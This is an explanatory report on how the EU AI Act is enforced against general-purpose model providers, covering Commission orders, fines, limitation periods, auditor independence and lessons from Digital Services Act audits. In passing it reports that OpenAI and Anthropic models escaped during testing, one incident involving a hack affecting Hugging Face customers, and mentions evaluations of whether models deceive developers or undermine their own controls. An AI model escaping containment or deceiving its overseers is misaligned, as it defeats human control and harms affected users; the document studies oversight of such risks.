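Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives. It can also require the provider to take measures to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these demands "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

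The first kind of order does not cover Article 55. If the Commission wants to order the California company to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks, it has to use the second kind. It can do that only after someone has examined the model in an Article 92 evaluation and the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The Commission could fine the company for breaching Article 55 on the basis of documents alone.

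Restriction, withdrawal and recall do not depend on an evaluation in the same way, but the Commission would have to justify such a severe step as necessary and appropriate. When a journalist asked on 11 September what the Act could do about escaped agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned all three measures and said they were for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

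How well such an order works depends on how the company distributes the model. The California company runs the October model on its own servers and could cut off EU customers within hours. If it had published the weights, a recall could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Before the Commission issues an order, Article 94 gives the provider the procedural rights of EU product law, including at least ten working days to be heard unless the matter is too urgent. The AI Office may use this time for another structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during this dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

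Commitments let the company avoid a finding against it and give the Commission safeguards sooner than a long dispute would. But a settlement can also end a case before any outsider has examined the model, leaving the Commission to rely on the company's account of both the problem and the remedy. A careful regulator would include outside testing among the commitments.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It also lets the Commission order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. It can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, and the regulation sets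 no maximum duration for the order.

### Proceedings for a fine

The Commission can ask questions, evaluate a model and demand changes without opening formal proceedings. It opens them when it is considering a fine. The formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg expects in December or January would probably be proceedings of this kind. They could end in a fine without an Article 92 evaluation, and so without an independent expert having seen the model.

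Article 101 lists four reasons for a fine:

- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models;
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it misleadingly;
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- refusing access for an evaluation.

The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

The Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, and can ask for longer if it gives reasons before the deadline. Its reply can run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The page limit is generous enough, but three weeks is short for a company that wants to repeat a disputed series of tests, so whether it can do so may depend on how readily the Commission grants extensions.

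The company can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file without redactions, but they may not share its contents with the company. Neither the company nor these advisers can see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel.

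An expert who evaluates a model for the Commission should write the report with the company's specialists in mind. If the Commission's findings cite the report, those specialists will read it and look for errors. They will want to know which version the expert tested, with what settings, how many times, and what the raw outputs were. If the expert cannot reproduce a conclusion from the records, the company may successfully challenge it in its reply.

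If the Commission finds no grounds for a decision, it closes the case. If a company building on the model prompted the case, the Commission must hear that company's views before closing it. The Commission can reopen a case if the provider breaks binding commitments, if the decision to close was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Turnover is measured over the preceding financial year.

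| Provider's worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |

Below €500 million, the fixed amount applies, so the smaller the provider, the larger the share of its income at risk. These amounts are maximums, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It also takes into account any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

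The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years. If the California company sent a misleading answer in November 2026, the Commission would have until November 2031. If it asked further questions about the matter in March 2028, it would have until March 2033. Even with restarts, the limit is ten years, which in this example ends in November 2036, plus any time during which a case about the decision is before the Court. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine.

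### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic face the objection that both companies' models escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters had not foreseen agents breaking out of a test.

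Bot Mutiny also reports that, according to an unnamed Commission official, the Commission will not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the hack affected customers in the EU. People familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

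The text supports the second argument more firmly, because the duty to assess risks under Article 55 extends to a model's development. The argument works best for a model already on the EU market, because its provider clearly has duties under that article. Scannell's reading is stronger for a model that the company has never released. Much may therefore depend on which models were on sale in the EU at the time. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined in September to say which versions were available there.

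OpenAI could also object that the hack happened in July, before the Commission had the power to impose fines. The Commission might reply that the duties had applied since August 2025, or that a failure to assess the risk continued after 2 August 2026. No court has ruled on any of this.

Before August, researchers and civil society organisations asked the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", Tech Policy Press reported, as the Trump administration increasingly criticised EU digital rules. The November open letter that Uuk summarises called for the whole range of measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines. Sending questions first is still defensible, because the replies may show whether the Act applies and a compliance evaluation has to wait for them.

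### Unpublished results and exposed complainants

The Act does not require the Commission to publish the result of an evaluation, and the procedural regulation does not require it to publish preliminary findings or a decision to close a case. If the Commission published nothing, the Lisbon firm could go on selling its tool without learning that experts had found the underlying model's safeguards weak. Other researchers could not check the experts' methods, and the public could not tell whether the evaluation was thorough. A provider could also tell customers that the Commission had examined its model and taken no action, and they would not know whether the model had done well or the Commission had run out of time.

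Companies that complain risk retaliation from the provider. The Lisbon firm depends on the California company for access to the model, its price and technical support. If that company learned who had complained, it could make all three worse without giving a reason. The complaint form requires a signature and an explanation of how the firm uses the model. The AI Office promises to treat this information confidentially, but under the European Commission's procedural regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents agrees that the Commission may give access to them when it opens the file. The firm can ask the Commission to protect its identity and business secrets, but the provider may still recognise it from the facts if only one customer uses the model in the way described.

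Individuals who report breaches have better protection. They can stay anonymous, and Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which prohibits retaliation, to them. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer in California with an American employer and contract.

There are also good reasons for confidentiality. Publishing an evaluation would help attackers if it reveals how a company guards its model weights or describes a way past the model's refusals that still works. Publicizing a baseless complaint can damage a company's reputation even if the Commission later closes the case. Companies also tell a regulator more when they expect it to keep the information confidential, and so far the Commission has depended heavily on what they volunteer.

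Most of these reasons apply much more to the details of an evaluation than to its outcome. The procedural regulation already provides for companies to mark business secrets in a Commission decision, so the Commission could publish a decision without those parts. It could also state which version its experts examined, what questions they tried to answer and what they concluded. If the conclusion concerns a flaw that attackers could still use, the Commission would have to delay publishing it until the provider had fixed the flaw.

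## Who may act as the independent auditor

Nobody needs a licence to audit an AI model in the EU. But to audit a closed model, an auditor needs access from either the Commission, which appoints independent experts, or the company, which engages independent external evaluators under the Code of Practice. The two roles have separate rules, so a laboratory eligible for one may not be eligible for the other.

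| | Independent expert | Independent external evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses them | The Commission | The provider |
| Source of the rules | Article 68(2) of the Act; Articles 3 and 4 of Regulation 2026/1755 | Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code |
| Whom they must be independent of | Every provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models | The provider that engages them, its subsidiaries and its associates |
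| Past contracts | The Commission considers at least the previous 12 months | No set period |
| Conflicts of interest | The expert makes a declaration | The evaluator needs a suitable policy |
| Confidentiality | EU professional secrecy and the Act's own rules | An agreement with the provider |

Suppose a laboratory tested a model for Google last spring. Under the Code, that contract would not prevent Google from hiring the laboratory again, but the Commission would have to take the contract into account if it wanted the laboratory to examine the same model.

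### Experts appointed by the Commission

Appointed experts must meet the same Article 68(2) criteria as the scientific panel: expertise in AI, independence from AI providers, and diligent, accurate and objective work. Regulation 2026/1755 adds little about expertise and much more about independence.

Under Article 3 of the regulation, the European Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, governance, management, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider, including the one under examination, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. The Commission must take its earlier appointments of the expert into account too, but the regulation doesn't specify whether these count in the expert's favour, as evidence of a good record, or against, as a reason to choose someone else.

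None of these ties excludes an expert automatically. The Commission could appoint a university laboratory that gave the California company a two-day course last January. The wording would also allow it to appoint one that earned half its income from the company, as long as it could still justify calling the laboratory independent. This flexibility is useful in a small field, but it makes the outcome hard to predict. The expert must remain independent for the whole appointment.

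Each expert the Commission appoints for an evaluation must make the same kind of declaration of interest as a member of the scientific panel. Panel members' declarations are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, but Regulation 2026/1755 does not itself require the Commission to publish those of the appointed experts.

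Experts will probably see trade secrets, and perhaps the model's weights, so the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. They can have their own security protocols or access to someone else's, which helps academics who work alone. They are also bound by the same professional secrecy as EU officials, even after the work ends.

A provider that doubts an expert's independence or competence can send the Commission reasoned observations. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the criteria. (The dismissal clause cites the wrong paragraph for these observations, apparently a drafting error.) The standard is high, but a lower one would make it easy for a provider to delay an evaluation or remove an expert whose findings it disliked. The Commission may also dismiss an expert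 whose circumstances have changed enough to put their independence in serious doubt, or who no longer protects confidential information properly.

There are three routes to appointment:

- The Commission publishes an open call with selection criteria. It can use the call to set up a standing list and later pick experts from the list without another procedure.
- It appoints a member of the scientific panel directly.
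- It buys the work through a procurement procedure under the EU's Financial Regulation.

The scientific panel is the quickest route because it already exists. It held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. But its members serve as individuals, as the European Commission (2025) specified when it invited applications. One professor may be enough to judge whether a company's test results support its conclusions, but running thousands of simulated cyberattacks takes engineers and a lot of computing. For that work, the Commission would more likely need an organisation, which it would have to find through a call or procurement.

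Panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their two-year term. That rule doesn't cover the months before the term began, so the Commission still has to look at earlier contracts when it appoints a member to an evaluation. Article 3 also doesn't prevent the Commission from appointing someone who supported the alert that led to the evaluation. That person could be fully independent of the provider, but their reputation could still benefit from finding the risk they had warned about.

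### Whether twelve months is long enough

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute bases its objection to the draft criteria on a comparison with the rules of two EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry within the previous three years. Its rules also cover consultancy, advisory boards and company lectures, even without a contract or pay. The European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests over five years, including research funding and intellectual property.

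These periods don't all have the same effect. The food agency's five years concern what an expert must declare, and an expert who declares a tie may still be able to serve. The more important difference is which ties count. Uuk argued that by concentrating on contracts, the Commission would miss research grants, free computing and seats on advisory boards.

The usual reply is that few people can do this work, and many of them have recently worked for a developer. Uuk accepted this and proposed a transition. Until 2 August 2028, past ties to providers would not restrict anyone, so an engineer could leave a developer and start evaluating models at once. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the 12 months before appointment would exclude an expert automatically. For the two years before those 12 months, the Commission would consider only ties to the provider under evaluation,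 and could still appoint the expert.

For the first two years, then, the institute's proposal is looser on past ties than the regulation the Commission adopted, but stricter on present and future ones. Experts could not have any current ties to a provider, and the current interests of close relatives would also count. Experts could not take a job with a provider for 12 months after the appointment, because an expert who hopes for one may write a more lenient report.

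The Commission adopted part of this. The final regulation requires declarations of interest, which the draft did not. The institute also wanted the regulation to require the Commission to dismiss an expert who had lost their independence, but it only allows the Commission to do so.

The regulation has no rule on experts' later employment, although it has one for a provider's outside lawyers and technical advisers. Those who see the Commission's unredacted file must report any job they take with that provider or its competitors until three years after the investigation. An expert who has spent two months examining the model could accept a job with its developer the following week, and the regulation would not require them to report it. A waiting period would close this gap and reduce the supply of experts less than a longer look-back period would, because it would not exclude anyone for a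 past job. It might still deter people who expect to return to industry.

### Evaluators engaged by the provider

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, requires outside evaluations in addition to the company's own. The outside evaluations are part of the full risk assessment, which a signatory carries out before release and repeats when certain changes in the model or its risks require an updated Model Report. Outside evaluators may therefore evaluate a model again after its release.

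The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contractual safeguards and a suitable policy on conflicts of interest. The Code doesn't prohibit a fee or specify how large a fee would amount to dependence. A laboratory that gets 3% of its income from the California company could afford to lose it as a client, but one that gets 60% would have to dismiss most of its staff.

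On competence, Appendix 3.5 requires significant expertise in the risk concerned and both skill and experience in evaluating models. A virologist who had never tested a language model would not qualify alone, and neither would a software engineer who knew nothing about viruses. Appendix 3.4 wants evaluation teams to combine the two kinds of knowledge and gives examples of suitable qualifications:

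- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Evaluators also need security protocols and, if they will see commercially confidential information, an agreement to protect it. Like the Act, the Code does not require audit skills, since under the Code outsiders only have to test the model. Anyone commissioning a full audit of the California company's claims would need to add someone with those skills.

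Evaluators have proposed stricter terms for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work inside a company. It excludes organisations that frontier AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. It also rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings and calls for evaluators to have full editorial control.

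The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticised its gaps. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the provider or a direct competitor, but not a job that ended last month, a recent consultancy or a job offer for next month. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

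Bak-Coleman found examples of each. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, assessed Anthropic in November 2026 with a team that included someone in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still an accurate "No". A former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not show the earlier job. A former OpenAI consultant who had contributed to GPT-4o's official safety report later co-wrote an evaluation of the model. These cases show that a careful evaluator can complete the checklist honestly and still leave readers unaware of a tie, though not that anyone changed a finding because of one.

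A provider's competitors can also have an interest in the result. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose any shares a competitor holds in it, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. The Code has a similar gap, because its definition covers dependence on the signatory but not on the signatory's competitors. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor. It isn't public whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control. If the Commission wanted to appoint Goodfire, it would have to consider a shared owner as one factor, whichever company's model was being examined.

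### When a signatory can do without outside evaluators

The Code has two exemptions from the requirement to use outside evaluators. A signatory doesn't need them for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk. It may also do without them if it searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified.

Suppose the California company releases a smaller, cheaper version of its October model in January. The October model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full risk assessment, the company has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the smaller model to cause the harm. The smaller model must not score higher on suitable benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that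 do not materially raise the risk. Finally, the company must have no other good reason, such as another known difference between the models, to expect a material increase in risk.

This is reasonable for a smaller version, since repeating every test on a weaker model would take evaluators' time for little benefit. A more capable successor would not meet the benchmark condition. The exemption applies risk by risk, so a model might need outside testing for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

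However, the company makes the comparison itself. An auditor would want to see the scores from every benchmark the company ran, including any it left out. The auditor would also want to check the choice of reference model, because a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without ever having had the full assessment. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it had skipped. The Code does not require the company to stop selling the newer model in the meantime.

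The other exemption depends on how thoroughly the company searched for an evaluator. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days, and the company must promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If no suitable evaluator comes forward, the company can continue with its internal tests, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

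A company could make such a search fail by offering terms that no serious laboratory would accept. An auditor should therefore ask for the call for evaluators, the terms offered, the list of applicants and the reasons for rejecting them. A smaller company may genuinely struggle to find an evaluator, since evaluators with little time may prefer better-known models. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies ask the AI Office for help.

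### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The terms "adequately qualified" and "no financial dependence" give a company a lot of discretion in choosing its own evaluator. The AI Office has responded by proposing to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented the proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and on 21 October published the European Commission's report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

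To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk and the skills to evaluate a model for it. To judge independence, the office considers whether the provider has managerial, financial or operational influence over the evaluator, the same three kinds of tie as in the Code's definition. The system is meant to be one that the office can communicate, at least in part, to the companies and evaluators concerned. It would also help the office decide whether a provider's outside tests are credible evidence of compliance.

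The office selected 20 organisations for the workshop, and experts from 19 attended. They generally received the proposal well but raised questions and concerns. Some wanted the scoring system clarified, and participants also suggested how to score financial and management independence. These forms of independence are the hardest parts to settle, because an evaluator can usually prove its expertise with published work, while its dependence on a client may come from a contract or the hope of future business.

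The office had selected participants partly for their experience evaluating models with systemic risk, so some of them were probably commenting on how it should score their own organisations. They know the work well, but they also have an interest in criteria they can meet. The report gives the office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

Scores would make the exemption for failed searches harder to misuse. If the California company claimed that no qualified evaluator existed for cyberattacks, the office could check whether it had already scored any highly. But a score can hide a weakness that a list of conditions would expose. If the office only added up the points, excellent technical skills could make up for a financial tie to the provider. A minimum score for independence would prevent this.

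The proposal does not apply to experts the Commission appoints. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop expressly excluded the requirements for the scientific panel and for experts in Article 92 evaluations. An evaluator with a high score could still be unsuitable for the Commission, most obviously if it had recently worked for another provider.

### Four hard cases

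**A non-profit that takes no fee but uses free model access** is not automatically independent under either set of rules. An access agreement is still a contract, so the Commission should consider it if it was in force during the previous 12 months. Under the Code, the company and the evaluator have to ask whether the non-profit depends on the access. If the California company provides €50,000 of free use for one evaluation, and the access ends with the evaluation, there is little dependence. If all of the non-profit's research runs on €1 million of free use a year, the non-profit is heavily dependent, because the company could shut down its laboratory by withdrawing access.

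Bak-Coleman also points out that the prospect of future access can influence an evaluator even when the present agreement is fair. The company can reduce this pressure by promising in writing to continue access for a fixed period whatever the findings. The non-profit can reduce it further by working with several developers, though it would then have more contracts to declare to the Commission. On these facts, the non-profit could probably act as an external evaluator if the free use is limited to the evaluation. The Commission could also appoint it, but would have more to explain.

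**An accounting firm that also advises the provider.** A large firm may have thousands of clients, so the California company's fees would be too small to make it financially dependent. But if the firm helped write the company's Safety and Security Framework, it should not assess whether the framework is adequate, because it would be judging its own advice. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would exclude a firm with significant advisory work of any kind. The Code is less clear, since it requires the auditor to be free from the client's control but does not list forbidden services. The DSA expressly bars auditors that have recently provided non-audit services related to the subject of the audit.

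If an accounting firm has a current advisory contract with the provider under examination, the Commission has a strong reason to refuse to appoint it as auditor. The firm could end its advisory work and apply later. It would then have to pass the competence test, and experience in auditing financial accounts doesn't qualify anyone to test a model for biological risks. Its experience with records and evidence would still be valuable in a team that included model evaluators.

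**A researcher who left the provider eight months ago** is not automatically barred from acting as the independent auditor, but the old employment contract counts because it falls within the Commission's 12 months. Four months later it would fall outside that minimum period, though the Commission could still consider it because the period in the regulation is "at least" 12 months. Under the medicines agency's approach, the researcher would face restrictions for another two years and four months. The Future of Life Institute's transition would allow the researcher to act as auditor now.

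The Code has no look-back period. Its criterion is whether the researcher still depends on the company. Many former employees of AI developers hold shares in them, and someone with a large part of their savings in the California company has a financial interest in the audit's result, no matter when they left. Selling the shares would remove that interest. The researcher should also not assess any safeguard they helped to build, and a colleague without such ties should approve the conclusions. With those precautions, former staff can be very useful, since they know where the company keeps its records and which tests are awkward for it.

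Public funding usually removes the financial problem for a government institute, but not the others. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter praised the UK's AI Security Institute for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those experts may have recently worked at the companies they test, or have shares or friends there. The UK institute also has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs noted, so it needs a company's cooperation to see anything that isn't public.

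Both sets of rules cover ties to providers, but neither covers ties to governments. An institute could qualify even if its government was trying to attract a data centre from the California company or bought the company's models for the army. The company might also fear that a foreign institute would pass its secrets to the security services. If the institute worked for the Commission, its confidentiality commitment would forbid that, and the Commission would have to assess the institute's security arrangements first. A government institute is probably the strongest of the four candidates on competence and money, but anyone appointing it would need to check carefully who else in the government has an interest in the company.

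### Who has tested frontier models, and on what terms

METR, Apollo Research, the security company Pattern Labs, and the US and UK government institutes tested the o3 model for OpenAI in 2025. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the testers had received early versions as well as the final candidates for release.

OpenAI kept considerable control over what the public learned. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), testers who examined the model before release had signed confidentiality agreements. They could publish afterwards, but only once OpenAI had reviewed the text and removed confidential material. METR did publish a full report. OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Testers who independently examined the released model needed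 no approval.

In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with assessors who work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for studying AI systems. Its protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods, publication and disputes. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers judge how far to rely on its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review how well the company's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

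OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the pilot falls far short of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise, but considered the partners credible and the investigations valuable, especially as nobody had forced the company to allow them.

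None of this is an audit under EU law. Some of it might count towards the Code's requirement for outside evaluation, since Apollo's questions are directly relevant to loss of control. The evaluator would have to be independent of OpenAI as the Code defines independence, and the work would have to meet the Code's standards for the model concerned.

METR and Apollo Research appear in both years. Organisations gain experience with frontier models mainly by working with the companies that make them, and the Commission takes the resulting contracts into account when it considers their independence. Refusing everyone with a recent contract could exclude the evaluators who know the models best, but if the Commission accepted them all, a provider might be audited by an expert who hoped to test its next model on friendly terms.

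The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and provide independent funding, because companies still choose their own assessors. Independent funding would remove the need for the company to pay the evaluator, but the evaluator would still need the company's permission or a legal power to access a closed model. Uuk wanted the Commission to pay for training, fund independent evaluators and keep a public register of those who have worked with the AI Office.

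The Commission can also use its own staff, who have no contracts with developers to protect. The chairs of the safety chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, more than double its present size, and warned that the office would have to recruit faster and pay more to compete for staff. Meanwhile, the office is using another workshop, announced in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, to seek advice on evaluators who work inside companies.

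## What compulsory audits in other laws have shown

The kind of audit that Spain proposed for AI models in 2023 already exists for large online services. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, must undergo an independent audit every year. Much like an AI auditor, their auditors must judge whether a company has dealt properly with loosely defined risks in software that it keeps changing, and the company holds most of the evidence.

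### How a DSA audit works

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the company chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. The Counter Extremism Project (2021), commenting on the draft law, found the arrangement fairly similar to audits in other industries. The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) require the company itself to check that the auditor is independent and competent before signing a contract.

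Under Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, an auditor must not have, in the previous 12 months, provided the company with non-audit services related to the matters audited, and must commit to providing none for 12 months afterwards. The auditor also may not perform the company's DSA audits for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

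Related services include consultancy, staff training and private tests of the company's content moderation. A firm that audits the company's financial accounts is still eligible, even if it is paid far more for that work than for the DSA audit.

A company can hire several auditors, or one auditor can subcontract part of the work. Each firm must be independent, but they can pool their expertise, so an accounting firm could check the records while a laboratory tests the algorithms.

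For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence, and must explain why if they cannot reach it. Auditors call this a disclaimer of opinion.

Unless the overall opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations in an audit implementation report, and it must give reasons for any it rejects. The Commission receives both the audit report and the implementation report. The company must publish them within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential material. Each DSA audit must cover the period since the end of the last one.

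### Results from the published audits

The first audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) appeared in November 2024 and covered 19 services. Three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, audited 17 of them, according to Albert (2025) in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, while KPMG audited TikTok and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Of the other two services, X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI. The reports totaled almost 3,000 pages, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes*.

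Most of the 19 audit reports under the Digital Services Act were negative. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 as negative, but KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the share at 84%, or 16 reports. The difference probably comes from reports that had negative conclusions on some duties but no overall opinion.

In late 2025, 23 services published audit reports. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Temu, a Chinese marketplace, and XNXX, another pornography site, had not published a report by December 2025.

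These overall opinions make the services look worse than the conclusions on individual duties do. KPMG, one of the main auditors, found that negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. If a company had 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one and so receiving a negative overall opinion. Anyone commissioning an AI audit should therefore ask for a separate conclusion on each claim or duty.

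The percentages for each round are shares of only the duties on which auditors reached a conclusion. Auditors reached no conclusion on between 17% and 20% of all duties for Facebook, Instagram and the fashion retailer Zalando. They cited insufficient evidence at Zalando, while the main reason at Facebook and Instagram was that the Commission was already investigating.

The duty companies failed most often was to tell people promptly what the company had decided about content they reported, and how to contest the decision. In 2025, 43% of audit reports had a negative conclusion on this duty. None had one on the transparency rules for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. An auditor can easily compare a late notification with a clear rule, but establishing what an algorithm is doing takes much more work. An AI auditor would probably also find a missing document more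 easily than a weak safeguard.

Even the overall opinions are not comparable between services. In 2025, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any duty but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. In the same circumstances, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Under the wording of the 2024 regulation, an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is negative.

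Companies are now publishing their third round of reports under the Digital Services Act. Some were still to come on 1 December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). In one published report, the auditor FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row and rejected the company's arguments against site-wide age checks.

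### Audit conclusions and Commission decisions

EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition. The group advises auditors, in many cases, to give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. Its stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen, which could change the conclusion. Albert thinks the firms also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them.

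In the first round of audits, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require companies to assess and reduce systemic risks. These articles are the closest equivalent to Article 55 of the AI Act. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million under both articles for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that the breaches continued until at least June 2025. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate.

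FTI did not follow the coalition's guidance when it audited X, and concluded that X had breached parts of both articles even though the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but did not give it to the auditor. Someone who read only X's published risk assessment would not have known this.

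X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these articles, citing the Commission's investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. It then hired BDO for the second audit, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

| Service | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AliExpress | KPMG, 2024: none on systemic risk | €550 million fine for failures in assessing and reducing risk |
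| X | FTI, 2024: partly negative on systemic risk; BDO, 2025: none on duties under investigation | €120 million fine for transparency breaches; systemic risk still under investigation in December 2025 |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY, 2024: none on systemic risk | Preliminary findings on researchers' access to data, reporting illegal content and appeals |
| TikTok | KPMG, 2024: none on systemic risk | Preliminary finding on researchers' access to data |
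| Temu | No report published by December 2025 | €200 million fine |

*EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists three fines under the DSA up to July 2026. The Commission issued its preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok in late 2025 (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Audit reports from the same season reached no negative conclusion on researchers' access for any service. This contradicts the Commission's findings less than it seems to, because the auditors had tested little and sometimes gave no conclusion, and the Commission's findings were still provisional.

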